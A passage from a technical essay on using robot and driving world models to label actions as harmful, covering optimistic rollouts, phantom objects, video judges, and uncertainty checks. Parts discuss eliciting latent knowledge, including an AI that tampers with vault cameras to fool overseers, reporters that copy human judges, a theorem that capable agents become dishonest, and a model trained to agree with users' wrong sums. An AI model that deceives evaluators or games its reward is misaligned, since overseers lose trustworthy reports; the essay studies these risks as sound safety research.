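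Some of the missing harm may have causes other than poor physical prediction. Sora 2 rejected 42% of the requests, so the team reworded some, and Veo 3.1 automatically rewrites every prompt. Filters against disturbing content could have removed accidents. The three open generators ran without such filters, though their developers may have kept accident footage out of the training data. Some videos may also have ended too early to show the harm. In 94% of cases, the documented hazard normally starts within three seconds of the action, but nobody measured how much video remained after the action.

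The same generators could depict many of the hazards when the prompt spelled out the consequence, but they often omitted the hazard when the prompt described only the action that should cause it. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 did respond to danger to some extent. In pairs of safe and risky versions of the same scene, both generated hazards more often in the risky version, Veo 3.1 by 21 percentage points and Sora 2 by 15. If a world model predicts harm too rarely but still ranks risky actions above safe ones, engineers can compensate with a lower threshold. A lower threshold doesn't help with the generators that never showed a hazard, because their outputs provide no ranking.

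### Why recordings of successes have this effect

The cart's recordings come from a controller that presumably slows down whenever it approaches the end of a shelf. Write x for the situation, a for the action, and π(x) for the one action that the recordings contain in situation x. Xu and colleagues prove a simple result about such data. Take any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, and define another one that ignores it:

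h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

On every recording, h and f give the same output, so they have the same training loss. We therefore can't tell from the recordings whether a model has learned what the action does. Xu and colleagues stress that a model trained on them can ignore the action but won't necessarily do so, because it may learn about the missing actions from related situations.

Now add one pair of recordings that start from the same situation, where one action leads to contact and another doesn't. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same log-odds u, and its cross-entropy loss on the pair is

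log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + log(1 + eᵘ) ≥ 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39.

If the predictor instead gives the two actions log-odds that differ by Δ in the right direction, the loss can fall to 2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2)), which approaches zero as Δ grows. Pairs like this therefore penalise a model that ignores the action.

A few accidents scattered through the data have much less influence. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 990 careful passes without contact and 10 close passes, three of which end in a bump. A model that ignores the action and predicts a 0.3% risk for every pass has an average loss of 0.020. A model that correctly predicts no risk for careful passes and 30% for close ones has an average loss of 0.006. The difference is only 0.014, compared with a loss of 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. Yet the model that ignores the action underestimates the risk of a close pass by a factor of 100.

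World models also train on images or latents, not on contact labels, which further weakens the signal. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that contact affects only a small part of each frame, so a loss averaged over the whole frame gives it little weight. They tested five pretrained robot world models on simulated interactions, about half of them related to failures, and compared the models with a baseline that repeats the first frame. The best model's object-tracking error was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

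One of the five, Cosmos3 Nano, predicted the robot's gripper much better than the objects, with an error 38% below the baseline for the gripper but only 3% below for the objects. The predicted gripper moved roughly as commanded, but the predicted objects tended to stay near their starting position even when the real push moved or turned them. In the cart example, a rollout with this error would show the cart's path accurately, but the worker or pallet wouldn't respond to the cart.

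Zhao and colleagues also took pairs of different actions from the same starting image and measured how well the model predicted the difference between the two futures. The pretrained Cosmos3 Nano had an error of 7.35, higher than the 6.06 from repeating the first frame, which predicts no difference.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that successful recordings cause the bias. They compared the DreamDojo world model before and after further training on a humanoid robot's recordings, which are mostly of successes. In the smaller version, the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed in its predictions rose from 14% to 92%, and optimism rose from 51% to 77%. The optimism percentages fit a test of about 39 cases, so the increase is from roughly 20 to 30 optimistic predictions. Part of this increase may also be because the original model rarely completed any task in its predictions.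 A larger version was no less optimistic, at 87% both before and after the training.

### Phantom objects and false alarms

World models also make errors that add harm. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared videos from five generators with real recordings of the same robot tasks. It used an object detector to find the objects in every frame, then counted phantom appearances, where an object turns up that isn't in the recording, and phantom disappearances, where an object vanishes although it is still there in the recording.

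In 92 recordings of a humanoid robot, the generators produced between 11 and 21 such events per 100 frames. In 210 recordings of a two-armed robot in a kitchen, they produced between 26 and 34. Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect. At the same resolution and frame rate, Cosmos Predict2.5 produced 52% more phantom appearances on the humanoid recordings than its predecessor, Predict2.

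If a phantom pallet appeared in front of the cart, even a perfect contact head would label a harmless pass "harmful". Khose and colleagues combine phantom appearances and disappearances in their published rates and don't study harm labels, so their results don't show whether false alarms or missed harms would be more common. Their detector also makes mistakes, so some events may be read-out errors rather than faults in the video.

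The phantom events weren't spread evenly. On the humanoid recordings, Predict2.5 did worse than Predict2 in 56 of 92 clips, and a group of its clips reached the highest severity score. A harm reporter could therefore learn these false alarms, and the cart would keep refusing harmless routes through some aisles.

An object that passes out of view can change into something else. Yang and colleagues describe a video from the larger DreamDojo model in which a dark cloth briefly disappears between the robot's arms. Where the cloth should reappear, the video shows a steel kettle, a yellow plate and a red object like a tomato. Human annotators rated 87.5% of the model's predictions with a fully hidden object as severe errors. The worker at the end of the shelf is already partly hidden, so the rollout could easily replace them with empty floor or a pallet. If the cart then hit the pallet in the rollout,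 the label would be "harmful" for the wrong reason.

### What training on failures repairs

The recordings lack failures, so the natural remedy is to add some. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos Policy on the original data plus 242 verified failures and 580 altered actions that had still succeeded. They trained a comparison model for the same number of steps on the original data alone.

The table compares the two models on new altered actions. Each cell gives the comparison model's figure first, then the repaired model's. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The altered actions used in training all came from LIBERO-Goal.

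| Tasks | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model missed far fewer failures and could distinguish them from successes, but it also raised more false alarms. It was the best of four models the team trained this way, and the other three still rated 38% to 43% of failures as successes. Most of the recordings behind the test actions were also in the original training data, so the results provide little evidence of how the models would perform in entirely new situations.

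A fall in optimism alone doesn't show that a repair worked. Xu and colleagues trained another version with every altered action labeled a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, this version had an optimism of 10%, compared with 17% for the correctly trained model. But it also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15, so it separated them less well from the failures. On new actions, it rated 58% of failures as successes. The cart's engineers could similarly misjudge a repair if they counted only missed collisions and ignored false alarms.

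The type of failure also matters. The team compared 140 failures from altered recordings with 140 ordinary failures of the robot's own control program. After the same amount of training, the average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered recordings and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. This fits the argument about pairs, since an altered recording matches a successful one up to the moment of the change. But the two sets of failures also differed in kind and timing, so the shared beginning may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

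The repair improved the values more than the predicted images, which is a further problem for decoded harm labels. On 231 of the failures, the share with a favourable value fell from 73% to 28%, while the share whose predicted image resembled a success fell only from 56% to 45%. For failures caused by a tilted wrist, favourable values fell from 94% to 24%, but 82% of the predicted images still resembled a success. A contact head that reads the positions of the cart and the worker from a rollout would depend on the predicted images, which improved less.

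The repair also didn't reliably work on kinds of failure missing from the training. When Xu and colleagues left out one kind of alteration at a time, the model still improved on weak grips and early releases, but on one group of failures with a tilted wrist, optimism rose from 58% to 70%. Similarly, training the cart's world model on failures with pallets might do little to improve its predictions about people.

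Zhao and colleagues produced failures on a much larger scale. They altered successful grasps in a simulator to create about 62,000 interactions and recorded the exact movement of every object. They then trained the world models on about 26,000 segments, nearly half of them from failed attempts, and added two training losses that give more weight to the objects and points of contact. For Cosmos3 Nano, the error in object movement fell by 28%, and by 35% for objects that weren't in the new training data. Training without the extra losses reduced the error by 25%, so most of the gain came from the data.

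The improvement was smaller on clips related to failures, which matter most for safety. Object error on those clips fell from 9.44 to 7.48 pixels (21%), compared with a fall from 8.67 to 5.47 pixels (37%) on the other clips. The difference between the two groups therefore grew, even though failures made up nearly half of the training segments. After the same training, another model, DreamDojo, got better at predicting the gripper but worse at predicting objects, with its object error rising from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels.

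When half of Cosmos3 Nano's training data showed a gripper closing without securing the object, its error on such contacts was 18% lower than after training on successful holds alone. But the model trained only on successful holds was still the best at predicting a stable grip. The cart's engineers would need data on both near misses and ordinary passes, or they might reduce missed harms but increase false alarms.

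In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do without recorded failures. They alter successful actions, have the world model generate several futures for each, and reward the futures that follow the action and look physically plausible. A learned scorer and a vision-language model assign the rewards. With the plausibility reward alone, the world model tended to generate nearly static scenes, or plausible movements that contradicted the action. With both rewards, its predictions improved slightly. This stage uses no measured outcomes, so it can make predicted failures look more believable without making the model predict them at the right times.

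In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues found that driving world models trained only on recordings of careful human drivers generate safe but inaccurate futures. For example, an earlier model kept the car on the road when instructed to steer off it. A conventional simulator can supply the missing dangerous manoeuvres. The researchers added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about 4 million clips of real driving. In some of the simulated clips, a program chose the steering and speed at random, so the car did things no careful driver would do.

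The added clips reduced the average deviation from the requested path by 27% for ordinary manoeuvres on real roads. For dangerous manoeuvres, the team had no real recordings to compare with, so they asked people which videos looked more realistic and followed the path better. The people asked preferred ReSim's videos.

ReSim also includes a head that scores the predicted video for safety. The head learned from CARLA footage and the simulator's penalties for collisions and other infractions, so its training labels were measured outcomes. The researchers tested the whole system on 300 real driving scenes in which one of two planners fails and the other succeeds. The planners averaged 47.7 and 47.2 out of 100. Always choosing the better trajectory would score 94.2, so the worse one must average 47.7 + 47.2 − 94.2 = 0.7. ReSim's choices scored 74.1, so it picked the better trajectory in roughly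 79% of scenes. When the world model was trained without the simulated clips, the score fell to 69.7, which corresponds to the better trajectory in roughly 74% of scenes.

The simulator data helped, but the system still picked the failing trajectory about one time in five. Choosing between a good and a bad trajectory is also easier than deciding whether a single one is safe. Random steering adds new behaviour by the cart or car, but not by the people around it. If the simulated workers never step out from behind a shelf, the world model can't learn from the extra clips that they might.

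### Why a good ranking isn't enough

The best evidence for world models comes from tests of whole robot control programs, called policies. Researchers run each policy inside the world model, estimate how often it succeeds, and compare that estimate with its success rate on real robots. Tu and colleagues did this for six policies, using the recorded actions from 90 sessions with each. The language model GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, and the predicted ranking of the policies was almost entirely correct.

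In a harder test, Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, let three policies act inside each of five world models on 17 tasks and compared the success rates for each combination of policy and task. The standard world model reached a correlation of 0.51. Two versions whose encoders had also learned to make the latents more predictable reached 0.57 and 0.62. The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.10, so these differences could be due to chance.

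The differences became much larger when the researchers generated each frame in two sampling steps instead of ten, which takes less computing time. The two improved versions then had correlations of 0.51 and 0.67, while the other three world models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. Anyone who needs millions of decoded labels has a strong reason to use the faster setting, but if they had tested only the slower one, they could lose most of the agreement with reality without noticing.

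A high correlation is useful for a company that wants to choose between policies. It doesn't establish that the labels for single actions are correct. Let s be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the world model turns a share b of real failures into successes and a share c of real successes into failures. The predicted success rate is then

s(1 − c) + (1 − s)b = b + (1 − b − c)s.

Suppose a world model shows a fraction b of real failures as successes and a fraction c of real successes as failures. A policy with a real success rate of s then gets a predicted rate of b + (1 − b − c)s. If b and c are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, predicted and real success rates correlate perfectly, however many failures the model misses. For example, if the model shows 60% of failures as successes and 5% of successes as failures, policies with real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%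 get predicted rates of 67%, 77.5% and 88%.

Predicted rates that match the real ones would rule out this particular example. But false successes and false failures can also cancel in an average, just as false alarms offset most of the missing contacts in the cart's 10,000 action sequences. A harm reporter trains on each label separately, and an average over 90 sessions doesn't show which sessions the model got wrong.

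Policies can also differ in ways that are easy to predict. A weak policy may often fail to reach the object, and a world model can predict that even if it gets every contact wrong. The cart's planner, however, has to compare action sequences that all look reasonable, where the outcome depends on a few centimetres or on what the worker does.

Finally, success rates contain almost no information about rare harms. If one session in a thousand led to an injury, the 540 sessions of Tu and colleagues would probably include none. A world model that left out every injury could still rank all six policies correctly.

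## Copying the world model and copying a human judge

Engineers can also label rollouts without a decoding head, by turning the imagined latents into video and asking a judge whether anyone gets hurt. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Tu and colleagues used GPT-5 this way to score success. A reporter trained on such labels can learn to predict what the judge would conclude, which may differ from what the world model predicts. Researchers have studied this failure since 2021, and it is easy to confuse with inheriting a world model's errors.

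### Direct translators and human simulators

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate action sequence, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences might tamper with the camera, so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. A predictor that gets this footage right probably represents the tampering somewhere in its internal state, and the problem is how to extract that information.

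The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's internal computation. It answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough for them to be confident about what happened. In the detailed version of the proposal, the reporter trains on latents inferred from footage of the actual outcome, much as the cart's head trains on encoded latents.

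This training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person who watched the footage would conclude. If people label every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complexity or computation time, and found a possible counterexample to each.

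There is some evidence that direct translation can work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They then trained linear classifiers on the models' activations, using only easy questions from Alice's prompts. On hard questions from Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful answers. But these models had learned the correct answers for Alice, so the information was there to recover, which is not the case when a latent state no longer represents the worker.

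Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model unambiguously "knows" a better one. They note that if the predictor is also wrong about a plan, the direct translator will answer incorrectly too. Their problem therefore excludes the case where the world model is mistaken, so even a complete solution wouldn't make the cart's harm labels true.

### Three cases in the warehouse

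Suppose the operator asks what the cart will hit if it passes close to the shelf. In all three cases below, the cart would actually hit the worker. By definition, the direct translator's answer matches the rollout, and the human simulator's answer matches what a judge would conclude from the rendered video.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong and honestly read | Nothing | Nothing |
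| The model is right and the video misleads the judge | The worker | Nothing |
| Both are wrong | A pallet | Nothing |

In the first case, the world model's rollout wrongly has the worker step back behind the shelf, and the video accurately shows what the rollout contains. Both reporters therefore give the same wrong answer, and only a better world model would help.

In the second case, the latents correctly represent the corner of the cart running over the worker's foot, but the image decoder leaves out the foot, so the judge sees the cart pass close by without hitting the worker. A direct translator would prevent this accident, while a reporter trained to copy the judge would allow it even though the world model had predicted it.

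In the third case, the half-hidden worker turns into a pallet in the rollout. The cart bumps into the pallet, but the decoder draws a gap between them. Replacing the human simulator with a direct translator would change the answer from "nothing" to "a pallet". That answer would still be wrong, but it would make the cart stop. Fixing only the world model would leave the judge misled by the video, as in the second case.

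### What judges of decoded video add

A judge is useful mainly because it can correct a head's read-out errors. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on people's scores of imagined clips and then looked for such errors. After a first round of 500 clips, they optimised action sequences to produce clips that the reward model rated as very good or very bad, and had a person score 200 of these. This can reveal clips that the reward model scores wrongly. But all of the clips came from the same learned dynamics model, so the procedure couldn't show where that model differed from the real game.

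Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state. In one version of their game, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and a standard agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. People could easily mark contact with the blocks as unsafe. The researchers warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise, as in the vault.

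A judge can also catch some prediction errors, because people and vision-language models have learned about the world from other sources. A person will notice if the worker vanishes in the middle of the aisle. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to penalise three faults of this kind: an object that moves though the gripper never quite touches it, an object that keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper withdraws, and a goal state that appears after a sudden jump. The judge must name the cause of the outcome before giving a verdict. But if the prediction wrongly shows the worker stepping back behind the shelf, there is no visible fault to penalise.

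Some instructions could have the opposite effect. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o's verdicts on rollouts as a training reward for a robot's control program, and warns GPT-4o that the video may contain artefacts. The warning is sensible if colours flicker, but if an object disappears, GPT-4o might dismiss the best available sign of a hallucination as an artefact. Training on the verdicts also rewards any behaviour that merely looks successful in the world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar control programs may misrank one that exploits a modelling artefact.

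Artefacts can also mislead a judge. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o's success scores got worse when its input also included the robot's wrist-camera view, where generated video contains more artefacts. The system therefore uses that view only to detect failures of the world model.

Vision-language models are imperfect judges even of real footage. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78 clips. It mistook about 10% of the failures for successes, but missed about a third of the successes.

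Suppose again that a world model shows 60% of real failures as successes and 5% of real successes as failures. A perfect judge would then label 60% of the real failures and 95% of the real successes as successes. A judge with GPT-5's error rates would label only 44% of the real failures as successes (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.10), but also only 63% of the real successes. Its labels therefore separate the two groups less well, so it is no better at detecting failure. Removing read-out error makes the labels more informative, but here it also increases the number of missed failures, because the labels then match the world model's optimistic rollouts.

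High agreement between judges doesn't show that the labels are true either. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) trained a vision-language model to score rollouts and compared its scores with people's on more than 5,000 videos. The scores matched exactly 88% of the time and were within one level 99% of the time. This model is a human simulator by design. The test shows that it predicts what people conclude from a video, but doesn't show whether a real robot would have behaved as it did in the video.

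Engineers need measured outcomes to check a judge's verdicts against reality, and they need a way to separate the judge's errors from the world model's. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) first showed GPT-5.4 the true videos of simulated tasks and found 209 clips where its verdict matched the simulator's record. In the main test, the judge scored generated versions of 80 pairs of successes and failures from these clips. Because it had judged the true footage correctly, an error on a generated clip means that the video is wrong or that its artefacts caused the judge to err. This selection leaves out outcomes that are hard to see even in true footage, so the test can't measure how often the judge gets those wrong.

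*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) separates the errors differently. Its world model generates both frames and a reward, and the researchers compare each with the true outcome. If the frames correctly show a failure but the reward indicates success, the read-out is wrong. If both indicate success when the robot failed, the rollout is probably wrong.

Engineers can also let the judge read the latents directly. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) replaced the image input of a Llama vision-language model with a robot world model's predicted latents, passed through a trained linear layer. They trained the language model to describe in words what the robot does, then used the descriptions to choose between plans. They report that the language model could recognise details of the outcome that it couldn't understand from reconstructed images. In contrast, *When to Act, Ask, or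 Learn* (2026) decodes the latents into images, has Gemini describe them, and uses a verifier to choose between the descriptions, so details can get lost at more points.

Reading the latents could fix the second warehouse case, where the rollout is right but the video is misleading. It can't fix the first case, where the rollout is wrong. Wu and colleagues trained their world model on both failed and successful attempts so that it could predict both. That training addresses a separate problem from how the judge reads the model.

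### What the impossibility result proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by representing the environment as a graph of random variables, with arrows for causal influence. An agent answers a question about a variable Y, such as whether the cart hits the worker. The answer is truthful if it equals Y, and honest if it is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's beliefs. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman and makes a wrong offside call is honest but not truthful. A direct translator attached to a mistaken world model can be honest but not truthful in the same way.

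An evaluator, E, rewards the agent with 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given the agent's inputs x,

the most probable value of E given x ≠ the most probable value of Y given x.

The first main theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent behaves optimally under every change in the environment's probabilities. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's answer, E, so its best answer is the most probable value of E. An agent this capable must also have an accurate model of the world, so when the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the agent gives the evaluator's answer while believing something else about the true answer, Y.

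The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. In training, an agent that predicts the truth then earns the same reward as one that predicts the evaluator's judgments. A training method that doesn't favour some capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluator, so it can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely, and it doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours them, for instance by using information about the agent's internal computation.

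Both theorems assume that the agent and the people asking describe the world with the same variables. The first also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, and that the best answers depend on the environment's probabilities.

For decoded harm labels, the evaluator is the world model and its head. Suppose the worker is missing from every rollout, so the label is always "harmless". If the real probability of a collision is 70%, the label is a learnable mistake and the first theorem applies. If it is 30%, "harmless" is still the most probable outcome, so the theorem doesn't count the label as a mistake, although no operator would accept the risk. The earlier result that a fully trained reporter outputs the labels' probability q covers both cases, so it is more useful for safety.

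The word "dishonest" may also not fit a harm reporter. The theorem assumes an agent that has learned how the world really works, but a reporter trained from scratch on decoded labels may have no more accurate belief to conceal when it gives a wrong answer.

### When sensors record some outcomes

If all the training labels are correct measured outcomes, the first theorem no longer applies. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an infallible video review checks a referee's calls after the match. The referee's best policy is to give an honest best guess every time, even though some guesses will be wrong.

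The second theorem can still apply if the sensor would fail in some situation outside the training set. For example, the cart's bumper switch might not close when a wheel runs over a foot. A reporter that predicts harm and one that predicts the switch would agree on every training example that doesn't include such an accident.

Training on a sensor that never fails can still reward the wrong goal if the sensor records only some kinds of action. Friedl and colleagues derive the second theorem from a more general lemma, which applies to any two goals that reward the same answers in training but different answers elsewhere. Suppose the measured outcomes all come from ordinary passes and bumps against pallets, and the world model predicts these correctly. Reporting the real outcome then earns the same reward as reporting the world model's prediction. A reporter that takes the world model's latents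 as input could easily learn to report the prediction.

Training on measured outcomes from one kind of situation where the world model is consistently wrong is enough to break this tie. But a reporter could still learn to give the real outcome for pallets and the world model's prediction for people. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their vault example. A person who operates the vault and tries to fool the other observers can label the results correctly, because they know what they did. These labels penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies a very thorough observer, who would still miss tampering that no human understands.

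The first theorem still applies when a few measured outcomes are mixed into a large set of decoded labels, because the reporter averages the two. If the real probability of a collision is 70% and the decoded label is always "harmless", "harmful" becomes the most probable label only if more than 71% of the labels for this situation are measured.

The calculation changes if the reporter can see where each label came from. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training example, then ask the model for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator. In their arithmetic test, a language model had to say whether a user's sum was right, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums. After ordinary training, it agreed with 48% of the wrong sums. When the descriptions correctly stated how easily the evaluator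 gave in, the average fell to 22%, but three of the nine training runs did not improve.

For the cart, engineers could mark each label as coming from the bumper switch or from a rollout, then have the reporter predict the switch's label. The reporter would no longer have to average the two sources where it has both. For a half-hidden worker it would have only rollout labels, so its prediction would depend on whether what it learned from pallets also held for people.

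## Why signals from inside the model are only partly independent

A cart's operator will have few or no measured outcomes for passes that endanger a half-hidden worker, so engineers need another way to find wrong labels. Many proposed checks require only the world model and its training data, and test whether several predictions agree or whether a rollout stays close to familiar situations. Such a check takes little compute and can run on every rollout, but it is only useful if it still works where the world model is wrong.

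### How many missed harms a check would find

In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 action sequences would harm someone, and the decoded labels missed 204 of these. Suppose engineers add a check that also catches about 60% of the true harms, and the cart rejects any sequence that either the labels or the check flags. If the check's misses are unrelated to the labels' misses, it misses about 40% of the 204, so about 82 harmful sequences go undetected. If it catches only the 296 that the labels already catch, all 204 go undetected.

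Write μ for the share of the labels' missed harms that the check misses too:

μ = P(the check misses, given that the action is harmful and its label is "harmless").

The labels miss 204 harms, and the check misses a fraction μ of those, so 204μ harms remain after both tests. The check is independent if μ is no higher than its miss rate over all harmful actions, which is 40% here. That overall rate puts almost no limit on μ. A check with 200 misses could leave no harms if the labels catch everything it misses, or 200 if the labels miss the same harms. To estimate μ, engineers need measured outcomes for harms that the labels missed, which are the hardest outcomes to get.

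A check can be independent without being useful. A program that rejected 60% of all sequences at random would also let through about 82 harms, but it would block 60% of the harmless sequences. Two checks can therefore be compared only at similar false-alarm rates.

### Checks that repeat the same mistakes

The simplest check is to train a second contact head on the same latents. In 198 of the 204 missed harms, the rollout contained no contact. In the other 6, it contained a contact that the first head failed to detect. A second head with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes would catch nearly all of the 6 and raise a false alarm on about 2 of the 198. Both heads would miss about 196 of the 204, so μ is 96%, even though the second head catches 59% of all harms. Agreement between two heads is therefore evidence against read-out error, but hardly any evidence against prediction error.

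A second world model, trained from scratch on the same recordings, can also correct some prediction errors. If the first model got a transition wrong because of its random starting weights, the second may get it right. But the recordings contain no collisions with people. Suppose this gap causes 150 of the first model's 204 misses, and the second model misses the same 150. If the second model catches 60% of all 500 harms, it misses 50 of the other 350, or one in seven. At that rate, it would miss about 8 of the first model's remaining 54 misses, so both models would miss about 158 harms.

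Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a world model for a four-legged robot. The model estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictors, which share 89% of their parameters. When Singh trained fully separate models instead, the ratio of error to disagreement after 100 steps (two seconds) fell by a factor of 1.8 on episodes kept out of training. But disagreement still understated the error. Even when each separate model continued from its own predictions, only 48% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

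Singh points out that disagreement among models can reflect only the uncertainty that comes from fitting a model to limited data. It can't reveal a flaw that all the models share.

Another check compares a safety value with its training target. In Nakamura and colleagues' filter, the target for V combines the classifier's rating with V's estimate one step later, and a large gap between V and this target shows that V hasn't learned its task in that situation. But the target comes from the same dynamics model as V. If the worker fades from every rollout and the classifier's rating ℓ is 0.5 at each step, then V = 0.5 matches its target exactly, so the gap is zero even though the cart hits the worker. According to *When World Models Lie*, both this gap and ensemble disagreement can stay small while predictions diverge from observations. Ensemble disagreement stayed low on the paper's slippery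 floor.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined five sizes of the world model TD-MPC2 on a simulated running task. Vakalis decoded physical quantities from the predicted latents and compared them with what happened in the simulator under the same actions. Models with larger errors in these quantities performed worse (rank correlation −0.90), but all five predicted rewards about equally accurately. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors and the worst predictions of what actions do. The gap between value and target was only weakly related to the physical errors (rank correlation 0.30). A good fit to rewards or values can therefore hide poor predictions of what actions do, though five related models on one task can't show how common this is.

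### Signs of instability in the prediction

Hansen and Wang make a good case for using signals from inside the model. They argue that hallucinations are concentrated where training data is sparse, and that the model's computations become less stable there. If they are right, a check doesn't need any examples of injuries, because it only has to detect that the cart is in a situation the training data barely covers.

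They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and image decoder get the scene wrong before any prediction. For example, the reconstruction of an unfamiliar maze may place the agent and the goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from the training data. An action-marginalised hallucination, described earlier, hardly depends on the action. In a scene-diverging hallucination, something implausible happens during the rollout, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

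They also propose three signals, none of which needs labels or further training:

- **Round-trip residual.** Decode an imagined latent into a picture, encode the picture, and measure how far the result is from the original latent: ‖ẑ − E(G(ẑ))‖, where G is the image decoder.
- **Flow instability.** The dynamics model produces each new latent by removing noise in several small steps, and at every step it has an estimate of the finished latent. This signal measures how much the estimate still changes in the second half of the process.
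- **Variance across seeds.** Predict the next latent several times from the same history and action, with different random noise, and measure how much the predictions differ.

All three signals rise with motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average motion in the latents. They tested the signals on 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each 24 frames (1.6 seconds) long. They scored each rollout by how much closer its pixels came to the real video than those of a baseline that repeats the last frame. Each signal's rank correlation with this score was about −0.80, meaning that higher signals went with worse rollouts.

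This result is encouraging, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured success. In a second test, they used the signals to identify tasks where the rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame. The signals reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so calm scenes are more likely to count as failures. The signals are also divided by motion, which makes them higher in calm scenes and could explain part of the correlation. The signals were better than motion at finding tasks where the model ignored the actions, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

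Both tests also compare rollouts from very different tasks. The cart's engineers need to tell good rollouts from bad ones in a single warehouse, where the differences may be much smaller.

The round-trip residual rises sharply on unfamiliar scenes. On ten new tasks, it averaged 3.9 before the model was trained on them and 1.0 after the researchers trained the whole model on 50 human-played episodes per task. When they trained only the dynamics model, on episodes of random or no movement, the residual was above 4, so most of the error came from the encoder and decoder. A cart that moved to a new building would probably trigger this signal.

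A worker who fades from a rollout in a familiar aisle is harder to detect. The rollout then shows an empty aisle, one of the most common scenes in the recordings, so the picture should encode back to nearly the same latent. If the model always loses the worker, the estimates will settle quickly and all the seeds will agree. Conversely, the variance should be high if the worker really might step either way, even when the model predicts both with the right frequencies.

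Hansen and Wang take the agreement among their three signals as evidence that the signals track something real. If three checks each missed 40% of harms and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only about 13 of 204 harms (0.4³ × 204). But these signals all use latents from one model, which learned from one set of recordings, so a rollout that wrongly shows a familiar scene can keep all three low. Hansen and Wang also tested only a 350-million-parameter model on simulated tasks, and they leave open whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.

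### Counting unfamiliar transitions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, a safety filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. It addresses the hallucination described earlier, in which the world model predicts that a robot, here a simulated car, will jump out of a failure region that the training data never covered.

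A density check that estimates only how common the predicted latent is in the training data will miss the jump, because the latent after the jump represents a car in an ordinary, safe position. The transition is unusual, so the check also has to consider the latent before the jump and the action.

To test this, the researchers trained a world model on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the failure region. They then trained safety value functions with different checks and compared them with the correct answer. With a density check on the latent alone, the value function rated 44% of unsafe states as safe. Including the action reduced this to 13%, and ensemble disagreement reduced it to 5%. The share of safe states rated unsafe was 1% with the latent-only check, 2% with the action included, and 7% with ensemble disagreement.

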